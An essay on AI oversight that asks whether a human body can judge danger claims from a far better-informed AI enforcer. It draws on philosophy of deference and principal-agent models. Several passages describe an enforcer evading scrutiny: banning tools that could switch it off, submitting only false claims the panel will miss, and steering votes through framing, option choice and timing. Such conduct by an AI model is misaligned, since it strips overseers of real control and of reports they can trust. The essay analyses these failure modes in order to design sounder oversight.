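# Can people meaningfully judge danger claims made by a far better-informed AI enforcer?

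## The arrangement, the objection and what would count as a rubber stamp

A narrow AI guardian is a proposed AI system whose only job is to stop people from building or using technologies that could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen or a cheap route to a nuclear weapon. Its proponents usually assume it would be more capable than any person or government, because it would have to watch laboratories, factories and computer networks worldwide and act before anyone finished a forbidden device. Such a system would itself be dangerous, so some proposals divide the power. The AI, called the enforcer, detects and stops banned technologies and has no other authority. A separate human body, called the listing body, has the legal power to add technologies to the banned list or remove them. It could be a council of states, a court, an expert commission or an assembly of citizens.

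Suppose the enforcer notices that a new method of DNA synthesis would let a small laboratory make a pandemic virus. It cannot act on its own. It has to submit a danger claim, which is a statement that a technology could cause grave harm, offered as grounds for listing it. The listing body then accepts or rejects the claim. Scientists, companies and governments may submit danger claims too. But the enforcer will usually understand the matter much better than the people who rule on it, so they may be able to do little except agree.

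### Origins

The early versions put both powers in one machine. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Sysop Scenario" in which a superintelligent AI becomes the underlying operating system of the solar system. Yudkowsky reasoned that if many independent superintelligences each ran their own territory, eventually one would attack the rest, or minds would be tortured inside some closed territory. Under a Sysop, people could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail with something like a computer's "illegal operation" error. The AI, rather than any human body, would use moral principles and facts to work out which operations are illegal. Yudkowsky held that even the choice to have a Sysop was not the programmers' to make.

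Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed something more modest: an AI roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested "fine-grained relinquishment", in which humanity gives up particular dangerous lines of technology and keeps the rest. Goertzel doubted that this could work without an AI Nanny "to guide and enforce the relinquishment". Guiding means choosing what to give up, so the Nanny would both make that choice and enforce it. It would have a built-in inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. But the Nanny itself would estimate what the majority would oppose, so this safeguard also depends on the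 AI's judgment.

The fullest argument for wanting an enforcer comes from Bostrom (2019). *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* proposes that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. To show what sufficient policing might look like, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious footage goes to a human officer who decides on a response. In one variant, the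 footage is anonymized and sent to 100 random citizens, and the authorities receive it if at least 10 per cent of them vote for further investigation. People therefore judge what the AI flags, but they decide about individual suspects, not about which technologies to ban.

An even narrower guardian is the "Gatekeeper" in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary of futures imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. The Gatekeeper is a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Its designers write the single entry on its banned list, so a listing body is needed only once the list has to grow.

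### Why keep the powers apart

An enforcer that writes its own list can ban anything that interferes with it. Goertzel's sketch includes a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals, which could plausibly cover a tool for correcting or switching off a faulty Nanny. Goertzel writes only "Oops" in reply to the case in which somebody spots a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody can undo the mistake.

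LessWrong's *Nanny AI* entry reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully benevolent superintelligence. If they are right, people should not count on the enforcer having sound judgment about what to ban. Bostrom also worries that a world government that falls to a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it operates only when several independent stakeholders give permission. A listing body applies the same idea to the list itself and lets people remove entries that turn out to be mistakes.

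Draft treaties against artificial superintelligence perhaps come closest to a worked-out listing procedure, though they rely on human staff and have no AI enforcer. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a technical division sorts restricted AI research into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "banned" research. When delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical staff can change the boundaries immediately for thirty days. The change then lapses unless a 15-member council of states approves it, by consensus or, if there is none within 24 hours, by majority vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a similar division the job of classifying research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers only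 enforcement and explicitly takes no position on what should be prohibited, so at least on paper the two functions can be designed separately. MIRI's procedure also shows how pressure to approve builds even among humans, because in an urgent case the people who know most act first and the council votes on a change already in force.

### The objection in steps

The case against the arrangement runs as follows.

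1. The enforcer has epistemic superiority: it knows more than the listing body about the question at hand, by a wide margin, and reasons about it more accurately.
2. The listing body depends on the enforcer for its evidence.
3. A body that cannot check a claim can only accept it or refuse it blindly.
4. So the power to list passes to the enforcer.

If this is right, the listing body keeps formal authority (the legal right to decide), while the enforcer gains real authority (actual control over the outcome).

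This is a special case of the broader worry that people will lose control of the future if superior AI systems make most decisions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the reasoning behind that worry and lists the counterargument that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people. The counterargument is fair but limited, because the good record of ordinary software depended on feedback that danger claims mostly lack. Someone who follows a route planner finds out whether they arrived, but if a listing body bans a technology and the ban holds, no catastrophe follows whether or not the danger claim was true.

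The Nanny's epistemic superiority is hard to deny, because its role nearly requires it. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognize a threatening invention, Goertzel told them to imagine an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. In that analogy, nobody expects the chimps to review the supervisor's findings. How much follows from superiority remains open, and philosophers who write about deference to a superior knower disagree about when knowing less is a reason to give up one's own judgment.

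Reviewers' dependence on the applicant for evidence comes from how institutions are set up, and institutions can change it. A listing body might run its own laboratories, hear rival advisers or consult a second AI. The history of bodies that rule on drugs, chemicals and surveillance requests helps show how far reviewers manage to get evidence from anyone else. Registries and officials that already receive danger claims generated by machines provide a more direct test.

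The objection depends mostly on people being unable to check the enforcer's claims. They could know less than the enforcer and rely on its evidence, yet still be able to check it, just as a person who could never have found the flaw in a bridge design may see it clearly once an engineer points to it. Whether this still works across a very large gap in knowledge can be tested with experiments in which weaker judges rule on the arguments of stronger AI systems. Yudkowsky made a related point about review boards for AI projects. A board can do some good without understanding the subject better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, provided that at least one leading project is less competent than the board, though the trouble it causes for all the other projects counts against it. This gives some reassurance about weak danger claims from companies or states, but none about a lone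 enforcer that is better informed than the board on every claim it submits.

The last step also needs a further assumption, because a body that blindly refuses every claim keeps its power, though to no good purpose. Power passes to the enforcer only if refusing a claim about millions of deaths is so frightening that the body accepts such claims by habit. Formal models of advice show when a less informed decision-maker does best to go along. Courts, parliaments and other overseers of experts show what happens in practice. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it, measure the habit itself.

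### Three questions inside one listing decision

Whether a technology is dangerous enough to ban depends on what it can do, how likely misuse is, and how much risk is acceptable. The enforcer's advantage varies across these three questions.

Bostrom's example of laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, shows the different parts of a danger claim. A technique that yields weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant would weaken barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons. Physics and engineering determine what such a plant could produce, but predicting who would want one and whether they would be caught requires judgments about human motives and policing. Bostrom judges that slightly cheaper nuclear power would not compensate for the added danger, though a government short of electricity might accept all of the physics and still disagree.

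The enforcer's lead is presumably greatest on capability, but even there, knowing more than everyone else does not always settle the matter. Bostrom quotes the 1946 Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who wrote it, were among the people best placed to know. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

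The enforcer's surveillance data would help in judging the risk of misuse, but a technology that nobody has yet used has no record of misuse. In his reasoning about the apocalyptic residual, the destructive people who might use such a technology, Bostrom spreads the probability roughly evenly over several orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilization with some future invention. Halving their number is a shift of only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which over a range three to six orders wide removes about 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, the figure Bostrom gives. An estimate like this depends heavily on the choice of range, and a lay panel can at least ask where the range came from.

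Data alone cannot determine what level of risk is acceptable. Bostrom counts an event as civilizational devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Someone who set the death threshold at 5 per cent instead would not be making a factual error.

I think people have less of a say than they appear to when the enforcer supplies the facts and they supply the values, so this split may not be safe.

 

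Suppose a listing body decides to ban any technology with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per decade of killing a million people. If the enforcer reports a chance of one in five hundred, the technology is banned. If it reports one in five thousand, the technology stays legal. The human threshold is the same in every case, so the outcome depends on the enforcer's estimate. Control over acceptable risk is worth having only if people also have some ability to judge the other two questions.

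### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Judging a danger claim usually means seeing the evidence, and the evidence for a danger can double as instructions for causing it. Bostrom illustrates the problem with an altered history in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a bomb. Few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless Szilard explains why, but explaining would spread the knowledge. A government ban on nuclear physics would be hard to defend in court and in parliament, because officials could not disclose the grounds in any detail. The ban would also be a clue, and some of the physicists shut out of their field would guess the secret.

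An enforcer with a true claim of this kind has a good reason to withhold the proof, but one with a false claim can give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. This makes it much harder for a listing body to escape its dependence on the enforcer, which it could otherwise reduce by hiring its own experts.

Closed hearings help keep the evidence secret, but a leak becomes more likely as more people see it. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the evidence, a council of 15 has a 14 per cent chance of a leak and a panel of 100 citizens has a 63 per cent chance. A broad panel, which many people would trust more, is therefore more likely to leak. Delegates who are convinced of the danger may also want the weapon for themselves. In actual history, Szilard enlisted Albert Einstein, who was eminent enough to get a hearing from any government, and the two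 wrote to President Roosevelt. Once convinced, the United States set out to build the bomb.

Bostrom cites Howard Morland, a critic of secrecy who wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive* in 1979 and objected that a few designated experts had the power to put topics off limits. A listing body that rules on sealed evidence is open to the same objection, even when it rules well.

### What a rubber stamp is, and how to measure one

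A rubber stamp is a reviewer who would have given the same verdict if the claim had been false. Whether a reviewer meets this definition does not depend on how often they say yes, and a reviewer does not need deep understanding to avoid being a rubber stamp. For example, a panel that cannot follow the chemistry is not a rubber stamp if it would have refused had an independent laboratory failed to reproduce the result.

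Discrimination measures this as the share of false claims a reviewer rejects minus the share of true claims the reviewer rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and a rubber stamp scores 0.

Suppose two panels each review the same 1,000 danger claims, of which 50 are false, and both approve 95 per cent. Panel A rejects 50 claims at random, so it catches two or three of the false ones. It rejects 5 per cent of both false and true claims, so its discrimination is zero. Panel B rejects 50 claims, 40 of which are false. It rejects 80 per cent of the false claims and about 1 per cent of the true ones (10 out of 950), so its discrimination is 0.79.

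A panel's approval rate reveals little about its discrimination, which equals (*r* − *b*) / *f*, where *r* is the share of all claims that the panel rejects, *b* the share of true claims that it rejects and *f* the share of claims that are false. The approval rate gives only *r*. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the panel rejects 50, discrimination could be anywhere from 1, if every rejected claim is false, to slightly below zero, if every rejected claim is true.

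As a measure, discrimination gives every claim equal weight, even though Panel B's ten mistaken rejections could include the claim that mattered most. It also leaves out any danger that the enforcer never mentions to the panel.

The adviser's expectations also affect which claims reach the panel. If an adviser expects Panel B to catch most false claims, and expects a rejection to damage its credibility, it may drop all 50 false claims before submitting anything. Panel B then sees 950 true claims, rejects its usual 10 and approves 98.95 per cent. The check is still working, mostly by deterring the adviser from submitting false claims.

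A cleverer adviser might predict which false claims Panel B would miss and submit only those ten along with the true ones. The panel would then approve 950 of the 960 claims.

| Case | Claims submitted | False claims among them | Approval rate | False claims approved | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, random rejection | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 47 or 48 | 0 |
| Panel B | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 10 | 0.79 |
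| Panel B, adviser submits only sound claims | 950 | 0 | 98.95% | 0 | No false claims to measure it on |
| Panel B, adviser submits the false claims it will miss | 960 | 10 | 98.96% | 10 | About −0.01 |

The approval rates of an adviser that scrutiny has made honest and one that has learned to evade scrutiny differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. To tell the two advisers apart, someone has to know independently which claims were false, for instance by planting a few false ones.

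## Philosophical arguments about deferring to a superior knower

A panel that approves every claim does not separate true claims from false ones, but this may do little harm if the enforcer is nearly always right. If the enforcer errs once in a hundred claims and the panel's own judgment errs once in ten, the panel will make fewer mistakes by approving everything. Several philosophers have argued on roughly these grounds that people who know less should defer to those who know more. If they are right, the listing body should defer to the enforcer, and it is unclear why anyone should set up such a body.

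### The case for deferring

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a layperson who has not done the research behind a belief, could not do it, and cannot assess the expert's evidence or may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that the belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, because people believe far more than they could check. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which took about 50 person-years of work on equipment and perhaps 50 more to collect the data. Many of its authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

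Hardwig accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a layperson must let an expert dismiss their objection, even one that may be devastating, because only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good. Suppose the members of a listing body question whether a synthetic virus would survive outside the laboratory, and the enforcer says it would and explains why in terms none of them can follow. By Hardwig's reasoning, they should drop the objection, even if it still seems good to them.

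Hardwig does allow laypeople to refuse to defer when they have grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among peers, who can test each other's arguments and catch cheats. The argument is harder to extend to the enforcer because a human expert usually speaks for a community whose other members could expose a false claim, while the enforcer has no peers. The listing body therefore lacks one of the usual grounds for thinking that an expert has good reasons for a claim.

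Listing a technology also binds other people, so the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority over action, the "service conception", is relevant. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following its directives than by following their own judgment. For Raz, the directive then replaces the reasons behind it, because the authority has already weighed them. He writes, in a passage quoted in Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, that an authority's decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others".

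The enforcer seems to pass this test wherever it is more accurate than the listing body. But then researchers bound by a ban would also do better to follow the enforcer directly than to follow a council that sometimes wrongly overrules it. The thesis alone therefore gives no reason to have a listing body.

Raz's second condition is more helpful. It requires that getting the answer right matter more than deciding for oneself. Most people would say that stopping a pandemic meets this condition. How much risk a society should accept in exchange for a technology's benefits is more plausibly something it should decide for itself. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* objects more broadly that the normal justification thesis fails to capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate.

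Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies Raz's structure to belief. According to Baril's review of the book, Zagzebski holds the preemption thesis, which says that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. Zagzebski adds that this reason is independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. Deferring in this way is very close to rubber-stamping. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, so the theory does not exclude machines.

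Some arithmetic shows the appeal of preemption. Suppose the enforcer is right about whether a technology is dangerous 95 per cent of the time, the listing body is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree in 32 per cent of cases, and the enforcer will be right in 89 per cent of those. The body will be right 95 per cent of the time if it always defers, but 82.5 per cent of the time if it overrides the enforcer in a random half of the disagreements. Overriding helps only if the body can pick out the disagreements in which it is probably right.

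*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that preemption yields problematic results, and *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) challenges it as a general policy. On the main rival view, the authority's belief is one more piece of evidence, though a strong one. With the same figures and even starting odds, the enforcer's claim raises the odds that the technology is dangerous to 19 to 1. A contrary hunch from the listing body lowers them to about 8 to 1, so the body should still agree with the enforcer.

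The two views lead to different conclusions when there is strong evidence from a source other than the enforcer. Suppose an independent laboratory cannot reproduce the enforcer's key result, and that laboratories fail in this way for 90 per cent of false claims but only 2 per cent of true ones. The chance that the claim is true would then fall from 95 per cent to about 30 per cent. Under strict preemption, the body would ignore the laboratory's finding, which seems wrong. But on either view, a body that has only hunches should nearly always agree with the enforcer.

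These calculations also assume that the enforcer reports what it believes. Zagzebski argues that we may presume other people tell the truth unless they have a special reason not to, because we naturally do so ourselves and they are basically like us. An AI system is much less like the members of a listing body than another person is, so this presumption is weaker for an AI. The case for deferring is strong if the enforcer is both accurate and honest, but the body has to find out whether it is.

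### Judging an expert who has no rivals

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A listing body is worse placed than Goldman's novice because it faces a single expert who knows far more than anyone else.

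Novices usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument. Goldman suggests that they can still watch a debate and notice whether one side keeps rebutting the other without being rebutted itself. This is an inconclusive sign of greater knowledge, and Goldman warns that a polished speaker can fake parts of it. A lone enforcer has nobody to debate. Matching it against human scientists would reveal little, since it would probably win whether or not its claim was true. A debate between competing AI advisers might reveal more, and formal models help to show when. Otherwise the body can check only the steps that outsiders can verify, which Goldman calls exoteric. For example, if a danger claim depends on certain parts being on open sale, a clerk can check whether they are.

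Agreement from other experts is worth less than it appears. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' believing it. The weight of their joint agreement is

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

If the second expert blindly follows the first, the second fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true if the second expert goes along 80 per cent of the time whether or not the claim is true. Suppose again that the enforcer's word is worth 19 to 1. If a scientist who endorses 80 per cent of its true claims and 20 per cent of its false ones agrees, that rises to 76 to 1. Agreement from a thousand scientists who each endorse 80 per cent of true and false claims alike leaves it at 19 to 1. Human experts who work from the enforcer's surveillance data may well be in this second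 position, because they all rely on the same evidence and so make the same errors as the enforcer.

Goldman treats ratings and credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Human examiners could certify the enforcer's chemistry only up to the limit of their own knowledge, and the claims that most need checking lie beyond that limit.

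Evidence of interests and biases is more useful, because a novice can often see it without understanding the subject. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. Similarly, members of a listing body need no technical training to be suspicious of a ban on tools for switching off the enforcer. Subtler biases are harder to detect. Goldman thinks this is especially true for outsiders when a bias infects an entire discipline, which is effectively the situation with a lone enforcer.

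Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if the novice never learns how it works.

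Successful bans prevent this kind of test, but the enforcer will make other claims that people can check. If it reports a centrifuge in a warehouse, inspectors can search the warehouse. It could also predict the results of harmless experiments. Goldman observes that an expert who picks the right answer from an enormous number of possibilities is unlikely to have done so by luck, so one exact prediction may be more informative than many yes-or-no verdicts. However, an enforcer that passes all these checks may still lie about things inspectors cannot check.

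### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Suppose the listing body does establish that the enforcer is accurate and honest. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gives a reason to worry even then. The argument is modelled on one that the philosopher David Estlund used to show where a concern for good outcomes can lead. In Danaher's restatement, it runs:

1. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of the procedure that produces them, and we should judge the legitimacy of public decisions partly by those outcomes.
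2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes these are.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. So authority should go to an epistemic elite.

Estlund calls rule by the most knowledgeable "epistocracy" and rejects it. He argues that legitimate procedures must be justifiable to people through reasons they can understand, and that superior knowledge does not meet that requirement. Danaher extends the worry to "algocracy", in which algorithms collect and organize the data behind public decisions and so "structure and constrain" what people can do. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both, even if no machine seizes power.

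Danaher distinguishes this opacity from the more familiar complaint that authorities collect and use personal data secretly and without consent. Privacy law can address hidden data collection, but full disclosure would not make an incomprehensible procedure understandable. Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find anything without its directions.

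*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by deliberate withholding. A listing body could face both. Its members could easily understand sealed evidence about a simple bomb if they were allowed to read it in a closed hearing, but such a hearing would not help them with a risk model that no human can follow.

Danaher holds that citizens must be able to scrutinize the factors that produce a system's results. This requires them to understand more than the system's general purpose, but not every detail. Discrimination is a different standard, because a panel can achieve it without understanding the enforcer's reasoning.

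One response to the threat is to resist the systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. Resistance may also be undesirable, because algorithms can find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss, and carefully built ones might be less biased than officials. Doing without an enforcer would be much more dangerous if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

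The other response is to accommodate the systems while keeping people involved, and Danaher considers four ways to do this. Human review, which European data protection law already required for some automated decisions, fails if nobody can interpret the process. If only specialists can interpret it, courts and citizens will depend on them, and epistocracy will replace algocracy. Drugs or implants that improve human thinking might narrow the gaps between people, but probably not the gap between people and the algorithms. Citizens could also turn surveillance back on the authorities, though someone would still have to interpret the recordings.

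The last option is to give everyone an AI assistant. Most people would have to trust whoever built it, and large organizations would still control the best data. Danaher also cites human-computer chess teams, where strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. Merging human minds with the algorithms might avoid this, but Danaher considers it highly speculative and doubts that the individual moral agent would survive it. Danaher thinks combining legal review with enhancement is the most viable route, though it may come too late.

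Danaher's argument is probably too demanding, because people already live under laws based on expert advice that few of them could understand. Danaher acknowledges this but regards it as a compromise that we should overcome if we can. Anyone who thinks existing expert-led government is legitimate enough will ask what an AI enforcer changes. The best answer seems to be that other experts can at least check a human expert's reasoning, but may be unable to check the AI's.

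### Whether opacity matters in itself

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies. In Volkov's view, opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense, so the case against algocracy needs a new basis. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by contrast, treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy in itself.

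Volkov's reply defends a divided arrangement less well than outright rule by algorithm, because the members of a listing body are human officials with duties to the public. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) argues that people in hierarchical institutions they did not choose to join have a right to explanations, which they need to argue their own case. Opacity endangers this right. A company whose method is banned would have a claim of this kind, and a body that merely repeats the enforcer's conclusion could not satisfy it. If Volkov is right, an appeal before judges with access to the sealed evidence might repair much of the damage, but some would remain if opacity is a defect in itself.

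In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to blind deference, in which people must accept the decisions of others without any means of controlling them. Following a doctor whom you can question and replace is not blind in this sense. A listing body that can refuse claims, remove entries and replace the enforcer is therefore less open to the objection, although these powers are of little use if it cannot tell when to use them. The public may have less control. Lafont extends the objection to randomly chosen citizens' assemblies that decide on everyone else's behalf, and an assembly that ruled on sealed evidence would be an especially clear case of blind deference.

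### Facts from the AI, values from people

A natural reply to all these arguments is that the enforcer should say what a technology can do and how likely misuse is, while people decide how much risk to bear. This division fits Raz's second condition well, and members of the listing body would decide only what they are competent to decide. But whoever supplies the facts can also influence the choice of values without saying anything false.

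If a technology has a one-in-500 chance per decade of killing a million people, the enforcer could also describe the risk as a 2 per cent chance over a century, as 200 expected deaths a year, or as a 99.8 per cent chance that the next decade passes safely. Such differences in wording can change decisions a great deal. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease. The safe programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but by 22 per cent when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

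The enforcer's choice of which options to present may have an even larger effect. Suppose most members of the listing body would prefer to license a technology under inspection, with a ban as their second choice and inaction as their last. If the enforcer presents only a ban and inaction, they will vote for the ban. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes a similar problem with the agencies and companies that build algorithmic systems, where the public sees outputs but not the compromises or strategic omissions behind them. A listing body could ask for more options, but it may not know enough to think of them.

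How much risk is worth bearing also depends on how people would respond to each decision, such as whether a ban would create a black market or whether a rival state would carry on in secret. The enforcer would supply these forecasts too, and they are hard to test because the body sees the consequences of only one choice. Some could be self-fulfilling. A warning that other states are about to defect, for example, may persuade a state to defect first. An enforcer that can predict how its audience will react can also choose the wording and timing most likely to win approval.

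The enforcer can also steer the result through its estimates of benefits. Suppose the body will tolerate one expected death for every ten lives a technology saves. If misuse would kill 200 people a year, the technology stays legal if the enforcer estimates that it saves 3,000 lives a year, but goes on the list if the estimate is 1,500.

Even the boundary between technical and political questions can be hard to see. Michael Livermore, in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, discusses Albania's plan to have an AI system choose government suppliers. Contracts can bring emerging communities into political life, and an algorithm that removes favouritism might remove this too, even though matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task. Deciding whether a ban on one DNA synthesizer should cover a similar machine used in hospitals could also involve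 both technical and political questions. Livermore also thinks that isolated workers who click "approve" provide only formal human control, and that real control needs institutions in which people argue and push back.

The division of labour leaves people more power when other evidence more tightly limits what the enforcer can plausibly report. Suppose independent work places a technology's risk between one in 700 and one in 300. A body with a threshold of one in 1,000 will ban the technology and a body with a threshold of one in 100 will allow it, whichever figure between one in 700 and one in 300 the enforcer gives.

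## What formal models predict when the adviser knows more

Economists have studied positions like the listing body's for decades, usually with a company's directors as the body and a manager as the enforcer. Their models mostly assume that decision-makers reason perfectly and know what their advisers want. Real panels don't, so the models probably overestimate how well they would judge. But where even a perfect reasoner would approve everything, teaching the listing body's members to reason better would not help.

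### When approving everything is the best policy

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models when someone with the right to decide loses control over the decision. A principal chooses among several projects that look alike at first, and an agent advises her. Either of them may investigate. The principal's investigation reveals the value of every project with probability *E* and otherwise reveals nothing. The agent's does the same with probability *e*.

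If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If she is not, she can accept the agent's proposal or do nothing, because at least one project would be so harmful that she dare not pick at random. The agent proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α measures how closely their interests match, and equals 1 if they always want the same thing. Her expected payoff is

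*U* = *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. The first term covers the cases in which she finds the answer herself, and the second those in which only the agent does.

Here the listing body is the principal and the enforcer is the agent. Suppose the body can work out the right decision for itself 5 per cent of the time and the enforcer can 95 per cent of the time (*E* = 0.05, *e* = 0.95), and let *B* = 1. If α is 0.9, the body's payoff before effort costs is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If α is 0.5, the payoff falls to about 0.50. If the body refuses every proposal it cannot judge, it gets only 0.05.

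So the body should approve whatever it cannot judge, even if the enforcer's interests match its own only halfway. In Aghion and Tirole's words, a poorly informed principal "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal. The body's record of approvals would look the same at either level of α, although one enforcer would leave it much worse off than the other.

The body also gains less from finding the answer itself when it trusts the enforcer more. The gain is 1 − α*e*, which is 0.145 when α is 0.9 and 0.525 when α is 0.5. A body that trusts the enforcer therefore has less reason to pay for its own laboratories, and without them it will be slow to discover that it trusted too much.

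The body cannot count on the enforcer to make checking easier, either. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can share information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. The agent gains from sharing it only if the fraction of its best payoff that it expects when the principal chooses is greater than *e*, the agent's chance of being informed. An enforcer with *e* = 0.95 would help only if it expected to keep more than 95 per cent of its best payoff when the body chose for itself, while a mediocre adviser with *e* = 0.5 would help if it expected to keep more than 50 per cent. This assumes that the enforcer pursues its own benefit, which its designers would try to prevent.

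Orzach and Quist (2024) present a more hopeful model in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*. An agent finds an idea, and a principal then investigates whether it is any good. The principal's checking can help the agent, because she sometimes rejects ideas that would have hurt them both. An enforcer that shared the body's aims and knew it could be wrong would have a similar reason to welcome scrutiny, but only if the body could find mistakes that the enforcer had missed.

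### What gives the adviser more control

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that increase the agent's real authority while the principal keeps the formal right to decide:

- **Overload.** A principal who supervises many agents or activities has less attention for each. An enforcer that submitted hundreds of claims a month would have this effect.
- **Urgency.** Less time for a decision means less investigation.
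- **Many superiors.** When several principals share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others.
- **Unanimity.** If all the principals must agree before they can intervene, the agent usually gets his way.

Having many superiors can help or hurt oversight. Each extra member may bring another chance of finding the answer, and members with conflicting interests have more reason to inform themselves and to use a veto. But the agent may also be able to play them off against each other. A unanimity rule favors the enforcer if a ban takes effect unless every member objects, but works against the enforcer if the ban lapses unless the members approve it, as emergency changes do in MIRI's draft treaty.

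Urgency is the condition most likely to apply to danger claims, and a calculation using Aghion and Tirole's model shows how strong its effect is. Suppose a ban would be useful for only 100 days, until a vaccine is ready, and the body has a 5 per cent chance each day of working out whether the claim is sound. Every day of checking is a day without the ban. If we ignore discounting, the body should stop checking and approve the ban once the days remaining fall to α/(1 − α) divided by the daily chance of success. With α at 0.5, this threshold is 20 days, so the body investigates for up to 80 days. With α at 0.9, the threshold is 180 days, which is longer than the ban would be useful, so the body approves at once. If the ban would be useful for only two weeks, a body with α at 0.5 would also approve at once.

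An enforcer with a weak claim might therefore gain by submitting it late. Aghion and Tirole raise this possibility without modelling it fully, and add that a principal could treat lateness as a warning sign and examine the claim more closely.

### Refusing everything is not judgment either

All this holds only if the agent's proposals are worth accepting on average. Aghion and Tirole mention cases in which α is "very negative", meaning that the agent might impose terrible decisions on the principal. Suppose α is −0.5 because the enforcer's mistaken or self-serving bans would do great damage, perhaps by stopping vaccine research. The body's payoff would then be about −0.40 if it approved bans blindly, but still 0.05 if it refused whatever it could not judge.

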